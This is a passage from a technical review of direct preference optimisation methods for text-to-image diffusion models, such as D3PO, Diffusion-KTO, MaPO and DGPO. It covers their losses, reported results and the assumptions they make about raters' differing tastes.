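The formula for $Q^*$ omits the normalising constant, which depends on the state. The omission is harmless at the first step, because both paths start from the same noise and the constants would cancel. At later steps the two noisy images differ, so their constants generally differ too.

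People can judge only the finished pictures, so D3PO also assumes that every step towards the preferred picture was better than the corresponding step towards the other. Yang and colleagues compare this to game-playing programs that reward every move in a won game. The assumption gives $T$ training examples for each label instead of one. But if a picture is preferred for its composition, it may still have badly drawn details, and D3PO then treats the steps that drew them as good.

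D3PO and Diffusion-DPO have similar losses but get their noisy images from different places. As Liu and colleagues point out in their survey, D3PO uses the intermediate images the generator produced on the way to a finished picture, while Diffusion-DPO adds noise to finished pictures. D3PO therefore doesn't have to approximate the intermediate images, as Diffusion-DPO does, but it cannot train on an existing dataset such as Pick-a-Pic, which doesn't include them. It needs new pictures and new judgements as training proceeds.

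Having people judge newly generated images can be a lot of work. In one experiment on making images match their prompts, Yang and colleagues generated a pair of images for each of 4,000 prompts and repeated this for ten rounds, so 16 people judged 40,000 pairs in total. After each round, the tuned generator became the new reference model, so the KL penalty limited how much the generator changed in each round but not how much it changed overall.

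Raters then compared four versions of the generator on 300 prompts, with five people judging each image:

| Training | ImageReward score | Share of human preferences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 | 14.7% |
| Preferred images only | 0.08 | 11.0% |
| Images weighted by reward | 0.17 | 18.7% |
| D3PO | 0.27 | 55.7% |

Training the generator only on the preferred images did not improve its results with the raters. This supports training on comparisons instead, as D3PO does by also learning from the rejected images.

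Separate tests of D3PO replaced human choices with measurable goals, such as a small file size or a high aesthetic score. D3PO used only comparisons showing which of two pictures scored higher, yet it did almost as well as DDPO and DPOK, which used the actual scores. These comparisons seem to be enough for such simple goals when the labels contain no errors, but human labels are much less consistent.

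D3PO can also use simpler feedback. To reduce deformities in anime characters, the researchers had people mark only the deformed images, and treated every unmarked image as better than every marked one.

### Diffusion-KTO: one label for each image

*Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues, 2024) introduces Diffusion-KTO, which uses likes and dislikes instead of paired comparisons. It was designed this way because websites collect far more likes and dislikes than comparisons. The method adapts KTO, a language-model technique named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Their prospect theory holds that people judge an outcome as a gain or loss relative to a reference point, and that each further gain or loss matters less.

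With a single image there is no second reward to subtract, so Diffusion-KTO subtracts a reference point, $Q_{\text{ref}}$. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\;\sigma\Big(w\,\Big[\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}-Q_{\text{ref}}\Big]\Big)$$

where $w$ is 1 for a good image and -1 for a bad one. The reference point estimates how far the policy has moved in general, using the average log ratio over unrelated images in the batch, and is never below zero. To do well, the policy has to make good images more probable by more than this general shift.

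With the numbers from the worked example, the preferred image has an implicit reward of $20\times0.02=0.4$ and the other has $-20\times0.03=-0.6$. If $Q_{\text{ref}}$ is 0.1, the values inside $\sigma$ are 0.3 for the preferred image and 0.7 for the other, and the utilities are 0.57 and 0.67. Each image contributes separately, so the two images need not share a prompt.

Diffusion-KTO also differs from DPO in how it treats surprising labels. In DPO, the strength of an update rises from 0.5 at a margin of 0 to 0.98 at a margin of -4. In Diffusion-KTO, it is proportional to the slope of $\sigma$, which peaks at 0.25 at 0 and falls to 0.018 at -4. An image whose label strongly contradicts the implicit reward therefore has almost no effect on training. This helps if the label is a mistake, but if the label is right, the generator learns little from one of its worst errors.

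The researchers tested other utility functions on points in a plane. With a function like the one in DPO, the model avoided the bad points so strongly that it also missed the good ones. A function that curves the other way behaved much like supervised fine-tuning and let the model produce some bad points. The logistic function best balanced avoiding bad points with producing good ones.

In their main experiment, Li and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Pick-a-Pic. They labelled an image good if it had won at least one comparison and bad otherwise, which gave 237,530 good and 690,538 bad images. During training, they sampled good images 80% of the time. Human judges preferred the tuned model to the original 75% of the time, to a supervised fine-tuned model 72%, and to the public Diffusion-DPO model 69%.

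The study collected 300 human responses on 100 prompts. If each of the three comparisons received 100 responses, the 95% interval for Diffusion-KTO's win rate against Diffusion-DPO would run from about 60% to 78%, so the advantage is probably real but its size is uncertain. Win rates based on automatic scores vary more. Diffusion-KTO beat Diffusion-DPO in 78.4% of comparisons according to ImageReward and 61.8% according to PickScore, but only 51.6% according to HPSv2.

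It is surprising that discarding the pairing would help, and the comparison can't show that it did, because the two models also differed in their utility function and in how often they trained on good images. The experiment also inferred likes and dislikes from paired comparisons instead of using real ones, so an image that beat one terrible picture counted as good even if it lost to several others. Real likes would share a weakness of pointwise scores, since some users are stricter than others.

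### What "no reward model" means

A developer who uses Diffusion-DPO doesn't have to design, train and store a reward model, or generate pictures during training. Skipping generation often saves more than skipping the reward model. In Flow-GRPO, sampling 24 pictures with 10 steps each takes 240 runs of the generator for one prompt, before any training on them. Diffusion-DPO needs four runs for one pair at one timestep. A single DPO update provides less information, so the ratio doesn't measure the total saving, but it helps explain why Qwen used DPO for most of its preference training. D3PO also needs no reward model, but it still has to generate pictures during training.

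The tuned generator nevertheless implies a reward. To score a picture with it, one can add noise, measure how much better or worse the tuned generator removes that noise than the original did, and average over many timesteps and draws of noise:

$$\hat r_\theta(c,x_0)\approx-\beta T\,\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\big[\omega_t\,d_\theta(x_t)\big]$$

Scoring pictures with DPO's implicit reward is slow and noisy, whereas an ordinary reward model needs only one run. But being able to do it shows that DPO also fits a reward to the labels and stores it in the generator's weights, so "no reward model" means only that there is no separate network. The method still relies on the Bradley-Terry model, and the implicit reward picks up the raters' biases, such as a preference for attractive faces.

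A generator trained directly on a fixed preference dataset cannot search for new pictures that fool a scorer, but it can still overfit the labels. Li and colleagues' claim that this training avoids reward hacking is therefore true only in a narrow sense. Rafailov and colleagues left open how over-optimisation would appear in DPO, and suspected that a slight decline late in one of their runs was an example.

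DPO and reinforcement learning have the same best policy in theory, but they can produce different models in practice. Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, in a language experiment with a known reward. DPO achieved higher reward for the same drift from the reference model, even when PPO trained on the true reward. Diffusion-DPO adds its own approximations, so this result may not carry over to images.

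The main drawback of direct preference optimisation is that it can train only on labelled pictures. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* notes that a reward model can score pictures for new prompts and be reused for several rounds of fine-tuning. A developer with 10,000 labelled pairs and a million unlabelled prompts could use all the prompts with a reward model, if its scores stayed accurate on them. With Diffusion-DPO, the developer could use only the 10,000 pairs unless someone labelled more.

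## Where direct methods fail and how they have been repaired

### A wider margin and a worse picture

Diffusion-DPO's loss can fall while the generator gets worse at modelling the pictures people prefer. In the previous section's worked example, the loss would still be about 0.31 if the denoising errors rose by 0.05 on the preferred picture and by 0.10 on the other. A higher denoising error roughly means a lower probability, so the generator would be less likely to make either picture. The lost probability would go to pictures that no rater compared.

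Raising the error on the rejected picture is also the easier way to lower the loss, because that error can rise without limit. The error on the preferred picture can't get close to zero, since some of the noise is impossible to predict.

Language models have a similar problem. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected answers were much lower after DPO, even on test data. For image generators, *Diffusion-SDPO* (2025) reports that training too strongly against the losing picture can also worsen the preferred one, because the gradients for the two pictures are misaligned in ways that vary across timesteps.

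A short calculation shows how this happens. Let $g^w$ and $g^l$ be the gradients of the two errors with respect to the network's weights. A DPO update moves the weights by $-\eta(g^w-g^l)$, where $\eta$ is a small step size, so the preferred picture's error changes by approximately

$$-\eta\,\big(\|g^w\|^2-g^w\cdot g^l\big)$$

This is an increase whenever $g^w\cdot g^l$ is larger than $\|g^w\|^2$. Two pictures made for the same prompt are often similar, so their gradients may point in similar directions. If the loser's gradient points the same way as the winner's and is twice as long, the update raises the winner's error by as much as training on the winner alone would have lowered it.

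One repair is to shrink the loser's gradient until the update no longer increases the winner's error, and Diffusion-SDPO's safeguard works along these lines. *PrefPI* (2026), which applies the loss to episodes of behaviour instead of pictures, caps the loser's error and penalises any increase beyond the cap. It reports much more stable training, but it also introduced gradient clipping and weight averaging, so the cap may account for only part of the improvement.

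Developers can also add the ordinary denoising loss on the preferred examples, which penalises the model for getting worse at them. Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2025) did this for a video generator in *Discriminator-Free Direct Preference Optimization for Video Diffusion*. The preferred examples were real videos, and the rejected ones were the same videos with frames reversed, shuffled, blurred or recoloured. Thirty people rated the tuned generator's motion 3.93 out of 5, compared with 2.32 for the original and 2.92 after supervised fine-tuning. The study didn't test the method without the added loss, so it doesn't show how much that loss contributed.

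### Pairs from other generators

Rafailov and colleagues recommend training on pairs sampled from the reference model, but public datasets mostly contain images from other generators. Hong, Paul and colleagues call this gap between the preference data and the reference model "reference mismatch" in *Margin-Aware Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models Without Reference* (2026).

Suppose a developer wants to fine-tune a generator that mostly makes photographs so that it draws cartoons, and the preferred image in every training pair is a cartoon from another model. The reference model gives cartoons a low probability, so the KL penalty is highest for the change the developer wants. Lowering $\beta$ weakens the penalty, but Hong and colleagues say this often damages image quality.

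Their method, MaPO (margin-aware preference optimisation), drops the reference model. If $E^w$ and $E^l$ are the generator's denoising errors on the two pictures, the loss is

$$L_{\text{MaPO}}=E^w-\frac1\beta\log\sigma\big(\varphi(E^w)-\varphi(E^l)\big),\qquad \varphi(E)=\Big(\frac{E}{e^{E}-1}\Big)^{\beta}$$

The first term is the ordinary denoising loss on the preferred picture. The function $\varphi$ turns an error into a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for lower errors, and $\beta$ now controls how steeply the score falls. With $\beta=1$, an error of 0.5 gives a score of 0.77, an error of 5 gives 0.03, and an error of 10 gives almost 0, so raising the loser's error from 5 to 10 brings almost no benefit.

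MaPO also gives the worked example a different loss from the version in which both errors rise, whereas Diffusion-DPO gives both the same loss. With $\beta=1$, MaPO's loss is 1.16 in the worked example, where the errors are 0.48 and 0.53, and 1.23 in the other version, where they are 0.55 and 0.60.

Hong and colleagues tuned the generator SDXL for East Asian cultural features, safe content and a cartoon style, using preferred pictures from FLUX.1-schnell. They measured mismatch by how much SDXL's own pictures differed from the training data, and found it smallest for the cultural features and largest for the cartoon style. Two AI judges rated MaPO about level with Diffusion-DPO on cultural features, ahead on safety and furthest ahead on cartoons. After training on 5,000 cartoon pairs, the model tuned with MaPO drew a landscape as a cartoon, while the one tuned with Diffusion-DPO hardly picked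 up the style. These results fit the explanation, but there were only three tasks, and they differed in more than mismatch.

The mismatch was even larger when the team taught SDXL to draw a particular object, such as one person's dog, from a few photographs. Yet MaPO scored only slightly higher than DCO, a specialised method that keeps a reference model, on similarity to the photographs (89.5 against 89.1). A reference model is therefore not always much of an obstacle, even when the training data differ greatly from what it generates.

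Leaving it out does save resources. MaPO took 14.5% less time than Diffusion-DPO to train on Pick-a-Pic and used 17.5% less peak memory.

It is less clear that MaPO makes better pictures when trained on ordinary preference data. Hong and colleagues report that MaPO scores higher than Diffusion-DPO on aesthetics (6.34 against 6.03) and the same on PickScore. Kang, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models*, tested the public versions of both models against untuned SDXL. Averaged over five automatic scorers, MaPO won 60.2% of its comparisons and Diffusion-DPO won 65.1%. MaPO did better than Diffusion-DPO on aesthetics but much worse on PickScore (54.3% against 72.6%). The two teams may have tested different versions of MaPO. MaPO's advantage seems most convincing for teaching a generator something new, such as a style.

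### A reference model that moves

Kang, Lim and colleagues keep the reference model but update it during training. They argue that Diffusion-DPO explores too little and often makes only subtle changes to the pictures. More aggressive training did not solve this. Raising the learning rate fivefold made the generator collapse, and cutting $\beta$ from 5,000 to 1,000 barely changed the results.

One method replaces the reference model with the current policy every 32 to 128 training steps. Just after each replacement, the two models are identical, so every implicit reward returns to zero and every pair's update returns to its initial strength of 0.5. Pairs that the policy had already learned to order correctly start to influence it again, and the penalty applies to drift from the new reference model.

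Without a limit, this repeated resetting ruined the pictures. The researchers therefore estimate how far the reference model has moved from the original generator:

$$D\approx\Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[\|\epsilon-\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t^w,t,c)\|^2-\|\epsilon-\epsilon_{\text{init}}(x_t^w,t,c)\|^2\big]\Big|$$

Here $\epsilon_{\text{init}}$ is the original generator's noise estimate, and the average covers a few preferred pictures from the current batch. Once $D$ exceeds a threshold, the reference model stays fixed. $D$ is a rough measure, since a model can change a lot while its average error stays the same.

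The second part of the method samples very noisy timesteps more often and gives their rewards more weight. The researchers found that implicit rewards are much smaller on very noisy images, so Diffusion-DPO learns little from the steps that determine a picture's layout.

The table shows how often each version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 beat the untuned generator, averaged over five automatic scorers.

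| Training on Pick-a-Pic | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO | 69.4% |
| Noisy timesteps sampled more often | 67.8% |
| Moving reference model | 76.8% |
| Moving reference model, noisy timesteps sampled more often | 77.0% |
| The previous row, plus extra weight on noisy timesteps | 78.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the winners | 76.8% |

The moving reference model accounts for most of the gain, and sampling noisy timesteps more often does harm on its own. Supervised fine-tuning on the winning pictures, with no comparisons at all (last row), beat ordinary Diffusion-DPO and came within two points of the full method. Most of Pick-a-Pic's pictures came from better generators than Stable Diffusion 1.5, so imitating them is enough to raise the scores. The moving reference may help partly by leaving the model freer to imitate them. On SDXL, a stronger generator, the full method scored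 69.3%, against 65.1% for the public Diffusion-DPO model. All these figures come from automatic scorers, so they don't show whether people would notice the improvement.

Kang, Lim and colleagues also checked whether each tuned generator's implicit reward was higher for the picture people had chosen. The public Diffusion-DPO model was right on 48.3% of 5,000 unseen pairs, no better than guessing, and their own model was right on 60.1%. The test used rewards at individual timesteps, which are noisy, so it may understate what the models had learned. Even so, Diffusion-DPO seems able to improve a generator without teaching it to tell good pictures from bad ones reliably.

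### The direction of the KL divergence

The KL divergence between two distributions depends on which one comes first. The forward divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}(p^*\|p_\theta)$, heavily penalises a generator $p_\theta$ that rarely makes pictures that the best policy $p^*$ makes often. The reverse divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}(p_\theta\|p^*)$, heavily penalises a generator that makes pictures $p^*$ would almost never make.

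Suppose there are only three possible pictures for a prompt: a good close-up, a good wide view and a blurry mixture of the two. The best policy makes them 60%, 39% and 1% of the time, but the network can reach only one of two compromises:

| Generator | Close-up | Wide view | Blurry | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread out | 34% | 33% | 33% | 0.37 | 0.91 |
| Concentrated | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.13 | 0.44 |

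Minimising the forward divergence selects the generator that makes blurry pictures a third of the time, while minimising the reverse divergence selects the one that makes almost nothing but close-ups.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment*, prove that Diffusion-DPO minimises a forward divergence if the pictures come from the reference model and there are many for each prompt. But the KL-penalised objective from which DPO starts contains the reverse divergence. Both have the same best solution, so the difference matters only because a real network can't reach it exactly. Li and colleagues argue that minimising the forward divergence makes Diffusion-DPO spread its probability too widely and produce diluted pictures.

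Their method, DMPO, uses the reverse divergence. Let $u$ be Diffusion-DPO's margin for a pair, $q=\sigma(u)$ the probability that the model gives to the recorded choice, and $\alpha$ a small assumed chance that the label is wrong. The loss is

$$L_{\text{DMPO}}=q\log\frac{q}{1-\alpha}+(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{\alpha}$$

DMPO's loss is lowest when $q$, the model's probability of preferring the winner, is $1-\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.01$, this happens at a margin of about 4.6, and the loss rises again if the margin grows wider. Diffusion-DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin widens. A label that strongly contradicts the model also has less influence in DMPO. The strength of an update is $q(1-q)$ times the distance to the target margin, which is 1.15 at a margin of 0 but only 0.15 at a margin of -4. Either property could improve training, whether or not the argument about KL is right.

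In a user study, Li and colleagues compared DMPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the untuned generator, supervised fine-tuning, Diffusion-DPO, Diffusion-KTO and another direct method, DSPO. Each comparison covered 100 prompts. Two or three people judged each pair without knowing which model made which picture, for 1,500 judgements in total. DMPO beat all five on general preference, visual appeal and match to the prompt.

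The automatic results suggest that DMPO's advantage over Diffusion-DPO depends on the generator. On Pick-a-Pic's test prompts, DMPO won 73.4% of comparisons on Stable Diffusion 1.5 when judged by PickScore, but only 51.5% on SDXL. Its win rate fell less under HPSv2, from 77.2% to 67.0%, while Diffusion-DPO did better on SDXL under the aesthetic scorer.

Concentrating on the best pictures can also reduce variety. In a toy experiment by the same team, the preferred points formed two clusters in a ratio of 6 to 4, and DMPO's samples gathered mainly around the larger one. An image generator trained with DMPO could similarly drop a style that a large minority of users like.

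### Letting a reward model label new pictures

None of these changes gives the generator new pictures to learn from. A developer can instead use the generator to make pictures, label them with a reward model, and train the generator on them with a direct loss. This largely removes the mismatch between the training data and the generator's output, and lets the developer make as many pairs as their compute allows.

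In *Curriculum Direct Preference Optimization for Diffusion and Consistency Models* (2024), Croitoru, Hondru and colleagues use the reward model to rank the pictures made for each prompt, and begin training with pairs far apart in the ranking. Seven pictures give 21 pairs. With three stages, training would start with the 3 pairs five or six places apart, then add the 7 pairs three or four places apart, and finally the 11 closest pairs. A reward model is less likely to be wrong about widely separated pictures, so the generator learns first from the more reliable labels. However, pictures far apart in rank can still have nearly equal scores if all seven are about equally good. Croitoru and colleagues report that their method matched Diffusion-DPO and DDPO with a tenth as many training images.

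Turning scores into winners and losers discards the size of the difference. PRDP (proximal reward difference prediction), which Deng and colleagues introduced in 2024, keeps it by treating training as a regression problem. For two generated pictures $x^a$ and $x^b$, the basic loss is

$$L_{\text{PRDP}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big(\big[\hat r_\theta(c,x^a)-\hat r_\theta(c,x^b)\big]-\big[r(c,x^a)-r(c,x^b)\big]\Big)^2$$

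where $\hat r_\theta$ is DPO's implicit reward and $r$ is the reward model's score. The best policy makes this loss zero, because its implicit rewards differ from the real ones only by a constant that cancels. If the scores differ by 0.2, the implicit rewards should differ by 0.2 as well, so there is nothing to gain from widening the margin further. The loss still fixes only a difference, though, so both pictures can become less probable together.

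#### DGPO: one comparison for a whole group

*Reinforcing Diffusion Models by Direct Group Preference Optimization* (2025) extends the direct loss from pairs to groups. Its method, DGPO, makes a group of pictures for each prompt and calculates their advantages $A^i$ as GRPO does. Pictures with positive advantages form the winning side and the rest the losing side, each weighted by the size of its advantage. In the notation of the previous section, where $d_\theta$ is the policy's denoising error minus the reference model's, the loss becomes

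$$L_{\text{DGPO}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}\log\sigma\Big(-\beta T\omega_t\sum_{i=1}^{G}A^i\,d_\theta(x_t^i)\Big)$$

DPO compares pictures in pairs so that the unknown constant $\log Z(c)$ cancels. With a group of pictures, the constant cancels because the group's advantages always add up to zero. For example, rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 give weights of 0.45 and 1.34 on both the winning and losing sides, so the constant counts equally on each.

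DGPO adds fresh noise to finished pictures, so it can use a fast deterministic sampler and doesn't have to train on the whole sampling path. It trained about 20 times faster than Flow-GRPO overall and almost 30 times faster on GenEval. Both methods started from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium:

| Reward used in training | Untuned | Flow-GRPO | DGPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
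| Text accuracy | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| PickScore | 21.72 | 23.31 | 23.89 |

DGPO also did slightly better than Flow-GRPO on scorers that were not used in training. After training on GenEval, however, DGPO's aesthetic score was 5.31, just below the untuned generator's 5.39.

A direct loss doesn't protect against faults that the reward doesn't measure. DGPO, for example, trains on pictures made in only about 10 sampling steps, which leaves them blurry. It therefore skips the least noisy timesteps, where the generator would learn the blur. Including those timesteps made the generator's pictures look much worse, but text accuracy fell only from 0.96 to 0.95.

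#### Debiased DPO: correcting cheap labels

Machine labels can also stretch a small budget for human ones. The difficulty is that a model's mistakes tend to go in the same direction, like the tendency of Qwen2.5-VL to give photographic realism less weight than people do. Pham and colleagues correct for this by having people label a random part of the data. Let $\ell(\text{human})$ and $\ell(\text{machine})$ be the DPO losses for a pair under each label. Their loss is

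$$L_{\text{DeDPO}}=\text{mean}_{\text{all pairs}}\,\ell(\text{machine})+\text{mean}_{\text{human-labelled}}\big[\ell(\text{human})-\ell(\text{machine})\big]$$

The second term estimates how much the machine's mistakes distort the loss and removes that distortion on average. The term is zero if both labels always agree.

The main test used 5,000 pairs from Pick-a-Pic. People labelled 1,250 of them, and Qwen2.5-VL, whose labels matched human ones about 83% of the time, labelled the rest. The table gives average PickScores.

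| Labels | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 human | 21.76 | 22.57 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 machine, simply mixed | 21.71 | 22.61 |
| The same labels, with the correction | 21.91 | 22.83 |
| 5,000 human | 21.88 | 22.84 |

Mixing in three times as many machine labels made almost no difference, while the corrected loss did about as well as 5,000 human labels. In a blind test, people preferred the corrected version's image quality to the mixed version's 57.3% of the time (95% interval: 53.7% to 60.8%). For general preference, the version with 5,000 human labels was still slightly ahead of the corrected one, winning 54.0% of the time.

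The correction can't make up for useless machine labels. When the researchers flipped machine labels at random until half were wrong, the corrected score on Stable Diffusion 1.5 fell to 21.65, lower than with the 1,250 human labels alone. The corrected loss is still right on average, but the false labels add noise to it.

### What still separates the two approaches

When a direct method uses a reward model to label new pictures, the generator can learn to make pictures that the reward model overrates, as it can in reinforcement learning. The two approaches then differ only in their loss, and the difference can be small. DGPO, which grew out of DPO, and DiffusionNFT, which its developers present as reinforcement learning, both add noise to finished pictures and train the network towards the high-scoring ones and away from the low-scoring ones. DGPO puts the whole group of pictures into one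 logistic function, so its updates weaken once the group is in the right order, while DiffusionNFT sets a separate target for each picture.

The source of the pictures and labels probably matters more. In DGPO's text-rendering tests, training on newly generated pictures worked clearly better than using the same loss on a fixed set from the original generator. But a program can check spelling fairly reliably, and the advantage may be smaller when the labels come from a reward model's estimate of people's preferences.

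## What each approach assumes about preferences

A reward model trained on pairs and Diffusion-DPO use the same formula to turn people's choices into scores, so they make the same assumptions about raters. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) identifies two approximations in the usual reward-model pipeline. Developers replace comparisons with a separate score for each output, and they rely on the reward model for outputs that nobody has judged. DPO avoids only the second approximation.

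### One score for everyone

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions that leads to the Bradley-Terry formula. Under these assumptions, every output has a single true score. Each rater adds a personal error to each output's score and picks the output that then seems better. The difference between a rater's two errors follows a logistic distribution.

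A single true score for each image cannot represent differences in taste. Someone who dislikes vivid colours counts as having misjudged the vivid picture. A bias that most raters share, such as one towards attractive faces, becomes part of the true score.

Suppose 60% of people always prefer picture A to picture B, and 40% always prefer B. The model has to explain a 60% win rate with one gap between two scores:

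$$r(c,A)-r(c,B)=\log\frac{0.6}{0.4}\approx0.405$$

The reward gap would also be 0.405 if everyone mildly preferred A and picked B 40% of the time. If the reference model makes both pictures equally often, the best policy makes A $\exp(0.405/\beta)$ times as often as B. With $\beta=1$ that ratio is 1.5 to 1, which matches the 60/40 split in choices. With $\beta=0.1$ it is about 58 to 1, so if 40% of people want B, they would almost never see it. This applies to both approaches.

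Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to rank outputs correctly. That is enough to pick the best of several pictures, but the KL-penalised objective also depends on the size of the gap between rewards. Doubling the gap of 0.405 would raise the odds from 58 to 1 to about 3,300 to 1.

Win rates also don't measure how strongly people prefer one image to another. Suppose the majority scores A higher by 3 and the minority scores B higher by 6. A wins 57% of comparisons, so the formula ranks A first, but B's average score is higher by 0.6. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) argues that a single policy for a mixed population should maximise the average score, and proves that nobody can learn this average from anonymous choices.

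They show that DPO instead ranks outputs by their Borda count, the chance of beating an output drawn at random from the dataset. Reward models trained on pairs do the same. The ranking can therefore depend on which alternatives the developers happened to collect, even with unlimited data. In one example, two equally common types of rater score three outputs:

| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
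| Type A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

Output 2 has the best average. DPO ranks it first if output 3 makes up 2% of the dataset, but ranks output 1 first if output 3 makes up 4%. HPDv2 mixes images from strong generators with images from weak ones such as GLIDE, so the choice of weak generators could affect which of two good pictures gets the higher score.

### What pairs cannot reveal

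Collecting more preference pairs doesn't necessarily reveal groups of raters with different tastes. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) prove this in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* with a case where half the raters have exactly the opposite tastes to the other half. If each rater makes only one choice between two outputs, the choices for every pair split evenly, just as they would if everyone were indifferent.

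Asking raters to choose the best of three outputs can distinguish these populations. Suppose one picture is muted, one moderate and one vivid. Half the raters score them 2, 0 and -2, and the other half score them -2, 0 and 2. Raters still split evenly on every pair, but only 12% would choose the moderate picture as the best of the three, compared with 33% if everyone were indifferent. Chidambaram and colleagues show that one three-way choice per person is sufficient to recover the mix of tastes if there are enough people, the outputs vary enough and each score is a weighted sum of known features.

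Some image datasets already record more than choices between two images. In ImageRewardDB and HPDv2, one person ranks at least four images, but splitting the ranking into unrelated pairs discards the extra information.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, distinguish three possible causes of an even split. People may waver, they may belong to fixed camps, or they may have no preference and choose only because the form requires it. Anonymous forced choices look the same in all three cases. An option to abstain shows how many people have no preference, and asking the same people twice reveals the camps:

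$$P(\text{two people disagree})-P(\text{one person gives two different answers})=\frac{\tau}{2}$$

$\tau$ measures lasting disagreement between people, from 0 to 1. In the 60/40 example, two people chosen at random disagree 48% of the time and nobody changes their answer, so $\tau$ is 0.96. If everyone instead wavered 60/40, two answers from the same person would also differ 48% of the time, and $\tau$ would be 0.

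Saravanan and colleagues tested these measurements only on simulated data. Pick-a-Pic's tie option is close to abstention, and about 12% of the examples in the dataset's first version are ties.

### Preferences that form a cycle

A single score per image also rules out cycles, because if one image scores above a second and the second above a third, the first must score above the third. The available evidence on image generation concerns whole generators rather than individual images. Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair (2026), in *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback*, examined Arena votes on eight text-to-image models, labelled A to H. Model B beat D in 52% of comparisons, D beat C in 52%, and C beat B in 51%, which forms a cycle. A second text-to-image dataset had a consistent order. In both datasets, one model beat all the others.

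The margins in the cycle are small enough that it could be due to chance. Even a real cycle between generators would not show that people's choices between images are inconsistent. Suppose everyone ranks the generators B, D, C on portraits, D, C, B on landscapes, and C, B, D on posters. If the three types of prompt are equally common, B beats D, D beats C, and C beats B, each two-thirds of the time, even though one score per image explains every choice. But if three groups of raters had those rankings for the same three pictures, no single score per picture could fit the pooled votes.

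Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, represent cycles by giving each output several numbers. In the simplest version, output $i$ has two numbers, $a_i$ and $b_i$, and the Bradley-Terry gap between outputs $i$ and $j$ becomes

$$s_{ij}=a_ib_j-b_ia_j$$

If every $b$ is 1, this is the ordinary difference between two scores. Three outputs spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1 would instead form a cycle, with each beating the next 70% of the time. On a language test built from cyclic preferences, the method was almost perfectly accurate, while an ordinary reward model did no better than guessing. It isn't clear that image generators need this method, because the votes comparing generators don't show how often people's preferences between individual pictures form cycles.

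### Ignoring minority tastes or serving them

A developer who wants one generator for everyone may treat unusual labels as noise. In *When Preferences Diverge*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) call these "minority labels", a term that covers both mistakes and real differences in taste. They asked 25 people about one pair of pictures from Pick-a-Pic, and 18 preferred the one that the dataset recorded as the loser.

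To measure the effect of such labels, the researchers reversed some of Pick-a-Pic's labels at random before running Diffusion-DPO. With 20% reversed, the average ImageReward score of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fell from 0.16 to 0.00, which cancelled about half the gain from training. SDXL's score fell from 0.87 to 0.70. Random reversals resemble careless clicks more than differences in taste, which probably occur mostly on certain kinds of picture.

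Their method, Adaptive-DPO, looks for minority labels by comparing the implicit rewards of the current generator and averaged copies from earlier in training. Let $e$ be the average probability that these models give to the opposite of the recorded choice, and $s$ the variance of their margins. The pair's weight in the loss is

$$W=\frac{1}{1+k\,s\,e}$$

where the constant $k$ sets how strongly the method reacts. With $k=1$, a pair with $e=0.9$ and $s=2$ has a weight of 0.36, while one with $e=0.2$ and $s=0.5$ has a weight of 0.91. The loss also demands a wider margin on pairs that look reliable. One weakness of multiplying $s$ and $e$ is that if all the models contradict a label by the same margin, $s$ is zero and the label keeps its full weight.

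Zhang, Liu and colleagues report that Adaptive-DPO outperforms earlier methods. But scorers such as ImageReward and PickScore were also trained on pooled choices, so they may give higher scores to a generator that ignores minority tastes. In the 60/40 example, halving the weight of the minority's labels would raise the inferred gap to $\log 3$, or 1.10. With $\beta=0.1$, the best policy would then favour A by about 59,000 to 1.

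Chidambaram and colleagues instead train a separate policy for each type of rater. Their method, EM-DPO, starts with several copies of a language model, one for each type, and alternates between two steps. It estimates from each rater's choices how likely the rater is to belong to each type, then trains each copy with DPO, weighting each rater's choices by the probability that the rater belongs to that copy's type. Suppose one copy gives each of a rater's three choices a probability of 0.8 and another gives each 0.3. If the two types are equally common, the probability that the rater belongs to the first copy's type is $0.512/(0.512+0.027)$, or 95%. If a future user's type is unknown, the method combines the policies so that the worst-served group loses as little as possible.

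Shirali and colleagues found that direct methods are limited when raters' tastes differ. A developer who has two pairs labelled by the same person can partly correct DPO for these differences. But even if raters of every type label every pair, a direct loss that reliably finds the best policy for the average score can use only the pairs on which all types agree. Using the rest requires individual reward models, which take more compute to train and more space to store. This gives reward models an advantage, but the proof doesn't show how large it would be for images. Researchers could test this with Pick-a-Pic's user identifiers.

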